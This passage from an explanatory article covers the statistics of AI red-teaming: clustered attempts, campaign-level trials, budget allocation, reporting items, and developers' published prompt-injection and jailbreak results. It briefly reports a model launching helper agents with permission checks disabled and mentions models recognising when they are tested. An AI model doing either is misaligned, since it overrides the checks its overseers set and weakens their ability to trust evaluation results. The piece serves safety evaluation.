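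Clustering raises these requirements. With 25 attempts per user and the beta model at ρ = 0.2, an upper limit of 0.1% requires 358 clean users, or 8,950 attempts, instead of 2,995 independent attempts. The prompts also have to resemble those the system will face, because a clean result on one population of prompts places no limit on the rate in another unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

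### When the trial is a whole campaign

In adaptive testing, the trial is the whole campaign, as Kaur argues, so the tester needs to count campaigns. By the same formula as before, 29 independent clean campaigns are enough to claim that fewer than 10% of such campaigns would succeed. A 5% limit requires 59 campaigns, and a 1% limit requires 299.

Few organisations could run 299 expert campaigns, but a smaller number can still provide strong evidence if they distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones well. The table shows how much failed campaigns reduce the odds that a system is unsafe. The rates in the first two rows are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real procedure.

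| Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | One failed campaign | Five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Factor of 9 | Factor of 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | No change | No change |

The campaigns in all three rows have the same success rate against unsafe systems, but a failed campaign is much stronger evidence of safety in some rows than in others. To judge the strength of that evidence, the tester therefore needs to know both the attack success rate and how often the procedure appears to succeed against a safe system, perhaps because its judge mistakes harmless output for harmful output.

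The factor of 59,049 also depends on the five campaigns being independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw, such as a faulty connection to the model, that would make them all fail against any system. Five failures would then cut the odds by a factor of only about 12. A model that recognises when it is being tested could have the same effect.

Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe. If the tester can only put an upper limit on q₀, the formula gives a lower limit on the value of a failed campaign.

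The controls need enough campaigns too. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the unsafe control and one of ten against the safe one, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 60% to 98% and 2% to 40%. Depending on where the true rates fall within those intervals, one failed campaign against the real target could cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 1.5 or by more than 50.

### Dividing a budget between users and attempts

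Extra attempts per user soon add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the limit of k/ρ given earlier. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A'Hern, 2021) gives an example from medical research. At ρ = 0.35, measuring each patient twice is worth as much as recruiting 48% more patients and measuring each once. At ρ = 0.85, a second measurement adds very little.

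The best number depends on cost. Suppose recruiting a user costs c, each attempt costs s, and each user makes m attempts. A budget B then pays for B/(c + sm) users. Putting this number into the formula for the variance of a clustered mean gives

variance = (σ²/B) × [c(1 − ρ)/m + sρm + cρ + s(1 − ρ)].

Only the first two terms in the brackets depend on m. The first falls as m rises, because each user's luck averages out. The second rises, because money spent on attempts can't pay for new users. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

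m = √[(c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a user costs as much as 100 attempts and ρ = 0.2, the best number of attempts per user is √(100 × 4) = 20. The table applies this to a success rate of 5% and a budget equal to the cost of 5,000 attempts, as in the running example.

| Attempts per user | Users (rounded) | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 48 | 238 | 1.89 points |
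| 20 | 42 | 833 | 1.65 points |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 1.66 points |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 1.99 points |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 3.1 points |

The plan with 4,000 attempts is no more precise than the one with 50. The difference between 20 and 25 attempts per user is negligible.

The formula for m doesn't include the budget, so a tester with a larger budget should recruit more users and leave the number of attempts per user unchanged. *Simple guidelines for efficient sample sizes in cluster randomized trials* makes the same point for medical trials, and suggests planning for a ρ halfway along the realistic range if ρ is unknown. This is fairly safe in the example, where 20 attempts per user keeps the standard error within 7% of the best achievable for any ρ from 0.05 to 0.5. The guidelines also suggest adding 10% more clusters to make up for differences in cluster size, but that would be far too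 few on a platform where one user makes a sixth of all attempts.

A tester who expects a clean result should ask each user for somewhat more attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a vulnerability to appear. Under the beta model with ρ = 0.2, about 50 attempts per user gives the lowest upper limit for the same budget. That limit is 0.82%, only slightly below the 0.94% for 20 attempts per user.

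Using very few clusters can make sense if ρ is tiny and new clusters are expensive. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* calculates pass-or-fail rules for quality checks. At ρ = 0.01, a rule using 26 samples from two clusters costs $1,260, while one using 20 samples from 20 clusters costs $10,200. Both keep the chance of each type of wrong verdict below 10%.

In automated tests, the clusters are often questions, and testers must choose between adding new questions and repeating existing ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its planning method therefore added new questions until none were left, and only then added new wordings of the prompt.

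### Users needed to compare two systems

Showing that a safeguard works can take many more users than estimating one rate. Suppose a safeguard halves the success rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. Each user makes 25 attempts, with a different group of users for each version. The number of users needed in each group is

7.85 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975] × (5.8 / 25) / 0.025² ≈ 210,

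where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which sets the error rate and the chance of detection, and 5.8 is the design effect. If attempts were independent, 37 users would be enough. Even with unlimited attempts per user, each group would need about 180. Having the same users attack both versions could reduce the number considerably.

The same limit applies to medical trials. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* considers a trial with 15 clusters in each group and ρ = 0.05, designed to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. The trial's chance of detecting that rise can't exceed about 62%, however large the clusters are.

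### Finding ρ before the test

These plans all need a value for ρ before the test begins. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* warns that a guess that is too low can leave a study severely underpowered. If the tester in the last example had assumed ρ = 0.05, the plan would have included about 80 users per group. With a true ρ of 0.2, the chance of detecting the safeguard's effect would have been about 41% instead of 80%.

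Values from other fields can be a poor guide. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range for ρ of 0.01 to 0.10 for medical and other health training delivered at clinics or on courses. In six of the seven datasets that Gan and colleagues used, the correlation between attempts at the same task was between 0.25 and 0.81. The seventh, which had only 21 results, gave an estimate of zero. In one dataset, 520 results from 13 tasks carried as much information as 30 independent results.

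Earlier tests of similar systems are a better source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well they predict precision. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each mathematics question from a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between repeated draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A pilot on 15 other source questions predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the factor measured on separate data was 3.52. (Both are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.)

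The ordinary design effect predicted a factor of only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The comparison test used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores unusually stable. Red teams that test most of a short list of scenarios would need to adjust for this too if their claim covers only that list.

Qiu also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Published results from ten randomly chosen AI systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Three systems were nearly enough. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 between systems, so the prediction could be far off for any single system.

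The method worked less well for repeated attempts. When Qiu scored whether a model solved a problem at least once in 16 tries, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time with ten templates. The pilot's estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0 to 0.61.

A safety tester could estimate ρ from an earlier exercise in which some attacks succeeded. Qiu recommends at least 15 clusters for a pilot, with several results from each, because pilots with six source questions could be off by as much as 38%. Using the earlier estimate also assumes that users differ in the same way on the new system. That may not hold if the developer has blocked the easy attacks, because then only the most skilled users can succeed and ρ may change. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes another option, re-estimating ρ partway through and adjusting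 the number of clusters, but warns that nobody knows how early such an estimate becomes reliable.

### What to report

Readers can judge a result from clustered or adaptive tests if they have seven pieces of information. The table lists them for a clean version of the running example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | Attempts, for a claim about the average user |
| Number of clusters | 40 users, none known to be working together |
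| Largest cluster's share | 2.5% of attempts |
| ρ and its source | 0.2, from last year's test of an earlier version |
| Stopping rule | 25 attempts per user, fixed in advance, with no restarts |
| Feedback available | Users saw the system's replies but not the judge's scores or each other's attempts |
| Interval method | Beta-binomial, one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.9% |

A report should give the exact numbers of successes and attempts alongside these items. If the tester can check the results at any time, the report should also name the anytime-valid method used, such as an e-process.

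Kaur's reporting template for clean results is much longer, with 22 fields. It includes the success rates against unsafe and safe controls, which readers need to weigh a failed campaign, but has no field for the stopping rule or the largest cluster's share. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which has a section on analysing and reporting results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

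### Developers' published results

Kaur did a preliminary review of nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the documents reported how results depended on each other. Brundage (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

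Results from 2026 show how much a reader can learn from just one item on the list, the number of scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an external test with 19 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and the rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts. Even if attackers had broken none of the 19 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar scenarios they could break within 100 attempts would be about 15%. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, the limit is 2.3%. Both limits assume that the scenarios are independent draws from a wider population.

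Whether a rate counts attempts or scenarios matters most for a figure from the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat gave the 2.09% as a single-attempt rate. If the 0.41% is also a rate per attempt, the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts could be anywhere from 0.41% to 56%, depending on how the successes were spread across scenarios. In the same card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's result on an external prompt injection benchmark as the best yet. Judging whether such a lead is more than luck requires an error bar on the difference between models, calculated by scenario.

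A large enough difference can be detected even when test results are heavily clustered. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the set amounted to only 20 independent attacks, the 32.5-point gap would still be about 2.6 standard errors, even before accounting for both models facing the same attacks.

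A greater concern is whether the improvement would hold against attacks adapted to the new model. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it ran regression tests on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers. The new red teaming provides better evidence about attackers who adapt. The strength of that evidence depends on how many independent searches OpenAI ran and how often the same attackers succeed against a model known to be vulnerable.

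Claims about very small percentages need especially large samples. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 launched helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of cases. That figure may describe only the cases examined. If it is a 95% upper limit on the rate in future use, it would require about 47,000 independent cases if one instance was observed, and more if there were several instances from one session or task.
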